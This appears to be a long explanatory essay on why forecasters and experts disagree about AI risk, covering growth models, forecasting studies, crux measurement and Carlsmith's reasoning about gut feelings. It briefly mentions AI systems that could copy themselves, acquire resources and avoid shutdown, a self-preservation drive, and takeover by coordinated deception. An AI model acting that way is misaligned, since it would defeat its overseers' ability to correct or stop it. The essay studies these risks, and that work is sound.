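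The argument for explosive economic growth is that AI could remove the limit that the supply of workers puts on growth today. Each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to use it, so in a standard model, doubling the machines alone raises output by only about a quarter. If AI can replace workers, companies can build AI workers as well as machines, and doubling both doubles output.

Suppose each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers produces 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest 30% of output, and 5% of the machines and AI workers wear out each year. The economy then grows by 10% a year. If AI researchers discover how to double that output to a dollar, growth rises to 25%, and some of the extra output can pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or a failure to align AI could prevent this faster growth, but people who predict steady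 growth need to say which of these will prevent it.

The case for 4% growth starts with the work that AI does not do. Suppose everything people buy needs several kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI makes some of them free and instant. People still have to do the rest at the old speed. If AI takes over half of the work, output can at most double. Doubling over 25 years would add about 2.8 percentage points a year to growth, bringing it to roughly the level the experts expect.

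A full list of things AI can do would not show how soon companies will use it. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. The economists also pointed to an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the slow spread of earlier inventions. Businesses have often needed decades to reorganise around a powerful technology.

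Both arguments can be correct, because they make different assumptions about how much work is left for people. The same calculation gives very different limits as that share shrinks:

| Share of work that people still have to do | Largest possible increase in output | Extra growth a year if spread over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 points |
| 10% | 10 times | 9.6 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 20 points |

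In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, while the explosive models assume that it can replace them almost everywhere. An economist could therefore expect 4% growth in the rapid scenario and still accept that growth would be explosive if replacement were nearly complete. But someone who expects AI to leave people only 1% of the work would need other strong reasons, such as very slow adoption, to keep expecting 4%.

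A forecaster whose median is 4% growth may also see some chance of much faster growth. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance of 3.5% growth and a 20% chance of 20% growth, their median is 3.5%, but their average is 6.8%. Karger and colleagues found that economists' range of plausible outcomes was much wider in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts.

The forecasting record gives some support to each side. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do, and even AI Digest's enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for it. But the tournament's forecasters overestimated how quickly companies would produce cheap hydrogen and build machines to capture carbon. An explosion would require a huge amount of construction as well as clever software, so the hydrogen forecasts are a reason not to predict one from AI's test scores alone.

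Higher test scores are also unlikely to end the dispute. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence would come from industries where AI and robots do nearly all the work. If output there grows several times faster than before, the economists should raise their 4%. If output is still limited by the few jobs people do, the models that predict explosive growth are missing something important.

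## What happens when opposed groups argue at length

People who disagree about AI can argue now rather than wait to see what happens to the economy. If one side has overlooked something, a long enough argument ought to reveal it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice, and both times the two sides were still far apart at the end.

### Four months in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was partly an experiment in persuasion, with bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted others' forecasts. After four months of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Karger and colleagues concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

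Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls because they doubted that they had ever changed their mind in a comment thread. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. He thought a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions.

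### Eight weeks in 2023

The Institute designed its next study with these complaints in mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, all recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

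The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned specialists in AI risk in three one-hour sessions. All participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, they each had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

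The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined that as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
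| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. Only one cited something like a new argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The organisers had also picked people with extreme views, who tend to give slightly milder answers when asked again because some of their first answers were extreme by chance.

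Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The two groups had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Understanding without agreement

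At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics were calm because they thought extinction would take many separate failures, killing everyone would be very hard, the case for danger was mostly theoretical, and people would probably see trouble coming and respond. The sceptics knew that the other side worried about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. They also knew about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones.

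More often than the concerned participants, the sceptics argued that a bad enough scenario calls for great caution even if it is unlikely.

This is good evidence that the sceptics were not simply unaware of the arguments against their view, but weaker evidence that either side had intuitively appreciated the strength of the other's arguments. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and 80 hours is short compared with the years over which most of them had formed their intuitions.

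### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. To compare them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much a person could expect, in advance, to learn from each answer.

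Their example is a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person sees a 20% chance that a certain reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the present one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

They have to, because anyone who expected to be more worried on average in 2030 should be more worried now.

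The value of the crux is the amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen can be measured as entropy, which is 1 bit when they put the probability at 50% and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 100%. At 25%, it is 0.81 bits. The answer to the crux question has a 20% chance of lowering that probability to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. The entropy would then be either 0.34 or 0.88 bits, for a weighted average of 0.77. The answer would therefore remove 0.04 bits on average, or about 5% of what the person would learn from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. About half of the concerned participants had at least one question this informative. For the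 median sceptic, the best question would remove nearly 10% of the uncertainty.

A crux can be worth little even if one answer would greatly change someone's estimate, because that answer may be unlikely. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could escape human control in certain ways, but they saw only a 1% chance of that finding. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because their estimate would then already have to be above 0.1%.

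Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would bring the two sides together. The best question was whether METR (the organisation that ran the trial with software developers) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The table shows how the answer would affect two participants, whom the study calls Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned).

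| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining Blake's and Yael's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that METR will find the abilities. They can therefore expect a gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use.

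The gap between Blake and Yael will shrink only if METR doesn't find the abilities. If it does, both will become more worried, but Yael's estimate will rise by far more points, so they will be further apart. The study found no question whose answer was likely to bring the two sides together in the middle.

Several much-debated questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems had almost none. If the answer was yes, the median concerned participant's forecast would move to 20% and the median sceptic's to 0.12%. Even impressive mathematics from AI would therefore probably not bring the forecasts of people like these much closer together.

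These measurements are rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant said that the chance of an existential catastrophe would rise to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any incidents, and individual answers included 6% and 90%. Participants also didn't forecast what would happen if several cruxes came true together, which might close much more of the gap than any single one.

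### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about later dates and about disasters short of extinction. Despite their different headline figures, the groups gave similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045.

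The next table gives the median estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction, halve the world's population, or push people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The figures in a column may not add up because each is a separate median.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

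Part of this agreement comes from the broader list of disasters. The two groups' medians for the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100 were still far apart, at 0.02% and 12%. The forecasters also won't live to learn whether their forecasts for the year 3000 were right, so the closeness of 30% and 40% should be given little weight.

The table is more useful as a description of the sceptics' intuition, which was largely about speed. One of them said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd to the 24th centuries. Fast progress since 2023 is therefore a limited reason for such sceptics to raise their estimates. They already expected very capable AI this century, but thought the delay would come afterwards, while companies slowly adopted it, engineers built capable robots, and people went on doing the many important jobs that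 AI still could not do. High test scores are weak evidence of how long those steps will take.

### Where each side starts

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about how well people can coordinate and how resilient the world is, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

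Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines smarter than themselves. The sceptics therefore listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive, much as Soares had recommended to Carlsmith.

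Both starting points are outside views, meaning they rely on how similar cases turned out, but neither set of cases is very similar to AI. Most of the inventions that spread slowly could not make plans. The mammoths did not design the humans who hunted them and could not test them first.

The participants' answers give this explanation some support. They considered a scenario in which, by 2030, there was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would respond much more to a demonstration of dangerous behaviour. But answers about the solution also depended on trust, since the concerned side would have chosen the experts who judged whether the problem was solved.

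### Other explanations

The choice of participants partly explains the result. The organisers recruited from opposite ends of the debate, so the study can't show whether people with moderate views would have been easier to persuade. It also involved only 22 people, and many in the concerned group worked on AI safety, which might make it harder for them to decide that the danger was small. But the choice of participants better explains why the gap was wide at the start than why it stayed wide after so many hours of contact.

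Social influence may have helped to keep the groups apart. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. Learning the answer to this second question would be expected to widen the gap by about 10% for a typical pair.

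One participant in the 2022 tournament wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Rosenberg and colleagues favor the more innocent explanation that people expect those they trust to change their minds only when there is new evidence. The study didn't test which explanation is right.

Karger and colleagues suspect something closer to motivated reasoning. They write that the lack of movement in 2022 would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, on questions where they would not soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, the researchers point out that the participants most worried about AI, whose forecasts were extreme only for the distant future, also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

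Honest reasoning could also produce this pattern. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away will give extreme forecasts only for dates that far off. People who assume that others think as they do will misjudge them more if their own view is unusual, as great alarm about AI was in that tournament. The sceptics' long-range forecasts were just as hard to prove wrong, so if delayed feedback encourages wishful or fearful thinking, it should affect both sides.

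Failure to converge is also less puzzling given that two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still move further apart. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both accept a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to 0.3% and the concerned person to 50%, which doubles the gap between them. Moving the sceptic to 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333, and eight weeks of discussion produced many arguments but few new observations.

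This calculation leaves out the other person's opinion, which is also evidence. People who thought the other side judged such questions as well as they did should have changed their own views a lot on learning what it believed, but hardly anyone did. Each group must therefore have considered its own intuitions much more reliable than the other's, and at most one group can have been right about that.

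### Experts who have not met the arguments

Unlike many AI researchers, the sceptics in the 2023 study had worked hard to learn the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. It found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The experts who were least concerned about AI also tended to know the least about ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew little about it, 41% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject.

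Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some of that may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their jobs and were much more worried than everyone else. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

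Experts may also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of them agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, the best-known example of instrumental convergence, although most didn't know that term. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic who used this to argue that alarm comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work would have about as weak an argument as Field's.

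Field also had each expert read one of four short passages, chosen at random, to see whether it changed their opinions. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. None had a clear effect. Less than five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent far longer and hardly changed their minds either. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey may not represent the profession, and those who had never thought about the subject may have been especially likely to ignore it.

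### A bystander's estimate

None of these studies shows which side is right about 2100, and the tournament's scores on short-range questions gave no reason to prefer either group. Even if both groups get equal weight, the combined forecast depends on the averaging method. The simple average of the 2023 study's final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, another common method, gives 1.7%.

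The two methods differ in how they treat very small probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the simple average would still be 10%, but the second method's result would fall from 1.7% to about 0.17%. The second method therefore makes sense only if people can reliably tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. The public's answers about extinction changed enormously with the wording of the question. Practised forecasters probably do better, but nobody has shown that they can make such fine distinctions about an event like this. This is a reason to prefer the simple average, or at least a figure well above 1.7%.

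Some decisions do not depend on the exact figure. The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned. One sceptic wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of such a disaster should lead to the same policies, because both were far too high.

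## When the head accepts a risk and the gut does not

One person can hold both sides of this dispute. Nate Soares had questioned Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, yet Carlsmith himself worked on that risk for years without feeling afraid of it. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith explains why he once treated his calm as a sign that his arguments might be wrong, and why he came to trust that calm less.

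### Surprised by what he had predicted

When Carlsmith first heard about the risk from AI, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong, but he couldn't picture what they described the way he could picture the charred cities and poisoned ash of a nuclear war. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked for a time, how to imagine an AI killing people, and the person said "whirling knives". Many people he met in the field accepted the arguments but still expected life to go on as normal. Carlsmith thought this was important evidence, since a person's gut can be wiser than their reasoning.

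Carlsmith's first reason for changing his mind was that people often fail to feel things they know. Young men going to war might have agreed that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die, but they didn't feel it until they got there. Everyone knows they will die, but a patient who sees the scans seems to learn it again. He quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who said that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

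These examples show that a person can feel calm about something terrible that is going to happen. They don't show how often calm is mistaken, because Carlsmith chose a war that happened and a death that comes to everyone. They are also mostly about how bad something is, rather than how likely it is. The scans may rightly change what the patient cares about, and they show that death will come sooner than expected, but death was already certain.

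Carlsmith's examples from AI are better evidence. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the latest ones, part of him was still surprised. A friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later, in April 2023, researchers published a paper on a simulated town of 25 AI agents, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt he became more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation too. But he would already have thought it very likely that he would see something like this, so he learned almost nothing new from the paper.

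Carlsmith calls the skill of catching this mistake "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase he credits to Trevor Levin. When an event contradicts what a person believed, they should feel confused and look for the error. In these cases, he had predicted the event, and only his gut was surprised. His earlier calm therefore couldn't have been a well-informed objection to the prediction.

One of his readers recognised the pattern from early 2020. A friend had persuaded the reader that Covid would kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the reader had even urged their university to move classes online, but was still shocked when it did.

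### How much more worried a person can expect to become

If a person can predict that a new AI system will frighten them, it seems they should already be frightened. As in the 2023 study of cruxes, a person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, weighted by probability, which limits how likely a large increase can be.

Suppose someone has 1% credence in an existential catastrophe from AI, but thinks there is a 20% chance that their credence will one day reach 10%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, their credence reaches 10% in 200. If it is accurate at that point, at least 20 of those 200 futures end in catastrophe. But a credence of 1% today allows for only 10 catastrophes in all 1,000 futures, so their credence can reach 10% in at most 100 of them.

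The same reasoning works for any multiple. If *k* is a number greater than 1:

chance that a credence ever grows to *k* times its present size ≤ 1/*k*

Carlsmith states this rule without naming it. Mathematicians call it Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) repeats Ville's illustration of a gambler who starts with one coin and tries to win everything the casino owns by playing fair games. If the casino has 1,000 coins, his chance of succeeding is at most about one in 1,000.

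| Credence now | Later credence | Highest consistent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The last row starts from one in five million, an estimate the philosopher David Thorstad once gave. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now considers even this too high and doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone who holds that credence must be 99.99% sure that it will never rise to 0.2%.

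The rule is a useful test for sceptics who are waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Suppose someone has less than 0.1% credence in catastrophe because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years, and the paper would raise their credence above 1%, then by their own standards their credence should already be above 0.1%.

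Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, tested a version of the rule on a betting market for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. If every candidate starts below a 20% chance and the prices are fair, five candidates on average should reach 20% at some point, because only one in five of those who reach it will win. Five candidates did reach 20%. The rule also predicted that eight would reach 12.5%, and ten did. So the number of candidates who rose and fell, which many commentators thought unusual, was close to what a fairly priced market should produce when a race has no clear favourite.

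There is no matching limit on how likely a small credence is to fall. One forum writer reports in *my ai vibes are shifting* that their gut estimate of the chance of doom had dropped from about 5% to 1% in a couple of years. Someone at 5% could consistently assign an 80% chance to falling to 1% if they also assigned a 20% chance to rising to 21%.

People who are nearly certain of disaster should think a large drop in that credence unlikely. Someone at 99% should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90%, because their credence in survival would have to rise tenfold, from 1% to 10%. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept observations as a reason for more concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for less. This breaks the same rule, because if bad news would raise a person's credence in disaster, the absence of bad news has to lower it.

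### When a rise is predictable

People can reasonably predict which way their credence will probably move, because only the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, has to equal their current one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will build AGI by 2070, a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no risk if they do not. The credence in catastrophe should be 4% (0.8 × 5%). It has an 80% chance of rising to 5% because AGI arrives and a 20% chance of falling to zero because it does not, so the average is still 4%.

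This person can be fairly sure of becoming more worried about something they think will probably never happen. The chance that their estimate rises from 4% to 5% is 80%, which is the most Ville's inequality allows, since 4% divided by 5% is 80%.

Grace suggested an everyday example to Carlsmith. Someone plans a long drive at three o'clock, but there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. As three o'clock approaches and the trip is still on, the chance of a car accident that day goes up slightly. It then falls during the drive, as less of the journey remains. Forecasters who in 2026 began to expect AGI sooner could likewise have become a little more worried without learning anything new about how dangerous it would be.

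Carlsmith thinks that people sceptical of AI risk should usually expect to grow calmer over time, and that a sceptic who keeps getting more worried should ask why. This expectation depends on when evidence arrives. If researchers could learn well before AGI whether it would be safe, someone who thinks it probably will be safe should expect reassuring news along the way.

Even a predictable rise has to be small. If AGI arrived on schedule and the person at 4% jumped to 50%, its arrival would explain only the step from 4% to 5%. They would need other evidence for the rest of the increase, or would have to admit that their 5% estimate had been wrong.

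Carlsmith found this kind of error in his own work. His 2021 report, which contained the six-step estimate of 5%, also gave a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Together, the two numbers implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. When he imagined facing a machine that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled the 5% estimate.

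### Which feeling to correct

Fear is also a gut reaction, and it can be too strong. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a person in 2023 thinks about the future model GPT-6. They see an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and put the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. But if they met a "scary smart" GPT-6, they would feel that the chance was 50%. Replacing the 20% with 50% raises their overall estimate today to 42%.

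The person's two sets of feelings are inconsistent, and someone could exploit this with a bet on a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. While they still believe the 20%, they would agree to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. Once it does, they think the ticket is worth $50, but they have to sell it for $30.

Ville's inequality doesn't determine which figure this person should change. They could raise today's 18%, or decide now to distrust the 50% they will feel later. Carlsmith accepts that the second choice is sometimes right. A person with a phobia of flying knows they'll feel sure of a crash once they board, but this is no reason to expect one beforehand, because they learn nothing new about the plane's safety by boarding.

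On AI, Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, who will have seen more. This is a good reason when the future self has learned something unexpected. It is weaker when the new system is just what he predicted, because then he has gained a vivid experience but little information, like the nervous passenger. The passenger can check the feeling against accident statistics, but nobody has such statistics for AGI. A person who expects to be frightened should therefore go back to the reasons for the original estimate instead of automatically adopting the frightened one.

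Gut feelings can also be too weak when a risk is close. Carlsmith suggests that people expect a frightening technology to arrive in a strange new world, so when it arrives in their ordinary lives, they decide it can't be what they feared. But he doesn't want to explain away every calm reaction like this, because if he would count future fear as a reason to worry more now, he has to count future calm as a reason to worry less.

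A frightening rise in a forecast followed by a safe outcome does not prove that anyone overreacted. In *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often accurate forecasts rise high for events that never happen. If the forecast probability of a catastrophe starts at 1% and changes smoothly, it will reach 10% in about 9% of cases where no catastrophe follows. By the same mathematics, the losing team should have reached a 90% chance of winning in about one in nine evenly matched sports games.

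They compared their formula with live forecasts from the broadcaster ESPN. The forecasts fitted it fairly well for 1,832 American football games. But in 13% of 8,261 basketball games, the forecast peaked at a level that only 10% should have reached, possibly because the forecasts overreacted to events on the court. Detecting this took thousands of finished games, so nobody could run the same test on people's fear of an existential catastrophe.

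### Good days and bad days

Carlsmith and several others report that their worry goes up and down. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well. On others the story of an AI takeover sounds too specific to him, since it needs powerful AIs that have long-term goals, deceive people in a coordinated way and then rise up together.

A person can calculate how much movement in their beliefs is reasonable. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that, on average, this movement should equal the reduction in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in their credence, *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). At a credence of 10%, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A swing from 5% to 15% is a change of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the movement. A person at 10% should therefore expect the equivalent of only about nine such swings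 before they learn for certain what happens. Someone who has one every week will reach that total in about two months.

Small changes can be far more frequent. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considers a credence that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. This takes 2,500 moves on average, or nearly five a week if the answer emerges steadily over ten years. Another researcher, Lawrence, replied that the credence might make hardly any noticeable moves if no evidence appears until a catastrophe happens. They agreed that a well-informed person's credence could reasonably move by a point during many weeks, but advised against trying to make it do so.

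Large weekly swings must therefore come mostly from mood or from which arguments a person is thinking about. Grace suggested the second explanation to Carlsmith, since nobody can keep all the evidence in mind at once. If she is right, a person would do better to write down the considerations that seem strong on good days and on bad days, then judge them together, than to report whichever number they feel that day.

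### What a nagging doubt may contain

Gut feelings that don't reflect some information may still reflect other information that the arguments leave out. Owen Cotton-Barratt makes this case in *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (existential risk). He had spoken with a respected professional in the field who accepted the arguments but did not find the work motivating in the way that work on poverty or animal welfare was. Cotton-Barratt thinks existential risk should be one of the world's top priorities, but he still encourages people in this position to spend time putting their doubts into words, and to discuss or write about them.

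He gives two reasons. First, people who use arguments to override their feelings will probably be bad at the many small daily decisions about what matters most, which no argument covers. Second, a written account of the doubt helps others, because either the field learns about a mistake or people with the same doubt can see why it is unsound.

Cotton-Barratt agrees that people should be unusually reluctant to trust their gut about existential risk before hearing the arguments. But because they learn about it entirely from arguments, they may forget that they know anything else relevant. Someone who has managed large projects, for instance, may doubt a story about a sudden takeover because they have seen how often complicated plans fail. He thinks the problem is worst for AI, where friends and colleagues who rightly take arguments seriously may discourage people from taking anything else seriously.

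When Carlsmith puts the feeling he has on his good days into words, for example, it becomes the claim that the catastrophe requires many separate things to happen. Other people can test that claim as they would any long chain of steps, but they can't check a doubt that remains a vague sense of unreality.

This approach won't resolve every doubt. One reader who works full-time on existential risk replied that the subject is too complicated for analysis to settle such doubts, and that some people already spend so long on them that they get little else done. A reasonable compromise is to examine a doubt for a fixed time and return to it only if something new turns up.

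### The cost of feeling it

Some people respond by trying to make themselves feel what they believe. A student describes the result in *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. Over about six months, he came to feel both that he would die one day and that his beliefs about AI were true. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and postponed exams. He also cared less about helping others and more about his own survival.

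Carlsmith replied that whether such feelings are accurate and how to live with them are separate questions. The student's experience suggests that the two are hard to separate. The student examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and thinks some of them improved, but he also thought less clearly and became worse at deciding which problems mattered most. Overall, he believes feeling the risk made him worse at forming true beliefs.

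He warns against generalising from his case. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time, and had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. Being frightened does little to help a person like that, but it may do more for someone who accepts an argument without acting on it.

### Researchers whose feelings changed

Yoshua Bengio understood the argument that AI could be dangerous in 2019, but it did not affect him emotionally until after ChatGPT appeared. According to TIME, his reaction was "visceral", and he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared the experience to thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

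ChatGPT contradicted Bengio's belief that human-level AI was at least decades away, so he was not simply noticing that events matched what he already expected. Once he expected human-level AI within 20 years, he had good reason to worry more about the near future, even if he thought the technology was no more dangerous than before.

Geoffrey Hinton's feelings seem to have followed an argument. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* attributes his alarm mainly to the possibility that digital intelligence has an unexpected advantage over human intelligence. He told The Spectator in May 2023 that he had been unable to sleep for months (*‘We may be history’*). But his feelings had not fully caught up, and he later told CBS News that the scale of the possible change was "hard to absorb" emotionally, as TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever about the future*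 reports.

Hinton's sleeplessness shows that he was sincere. But if his argument caused his fear, someone who has already weighed the argument should not count the fear as further evidence.

Carlsmith spent much of a year writing out the most promising plan he knew for making superhuman AI safe, and he became more pessimistic from thinking through the details rather than from seeing anything new. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He was about to start work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and wrote that part of him was excited while another part "feels heavier".

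Fear can also ease. In December 2025, Richard Smith was depressed while working on a book about AI and human extinction, and he ranted about the end of days to guests at his brother's sixtieth birthday. In *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, Smith (2026) recalls that every new piece of evidence had seemed worse than the last. Such a run of bad news can be real, but someone who expects the next piece to be worse too should either raise their estimate of the risk immediately or check whether they are looking only for bad news.

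### When calm is evidence

Feeling calm about a risk is evidence about that risk only if the person would feel different were it real. The dirty car and tufts of grass outside Carlsmith's window would have looked the same whether or not superhuman AI was going to be dangerous. Calm that comes from such surroundings shows only that the person has not yet seen superhuman AI.

Suppose that, before AGI exists, 90 out of 100 researchers would feel calm if it were going to be safe, and 80 would feel calm if it were going to be dangerous. A researcher who puts the chance of danger at 20% and notices that they feel calm should lower that estimate only to about 18%. Now suppose they have worked closely with an AGI for a year, and that 70 out of 100 people in that position would feel calm if it were safe, but only 20 if it were dangerous. If they feel calm, they should lower an estimate of 20% to about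 7%.

Researchers who accept a risk but feel calm about it can test that calm by writing down, before the next major AI system appears, what they expect it to do and how they expect to feel about it. If it does what they predicted and they are suddenly frightened, their earlier calm was probably a failure to imagine it. If they expected to be frightened and are not, they should try to say what reassured them. A specific answer, such as that the system reliably admitted its mistakes, is better evidence than the feeling alone.

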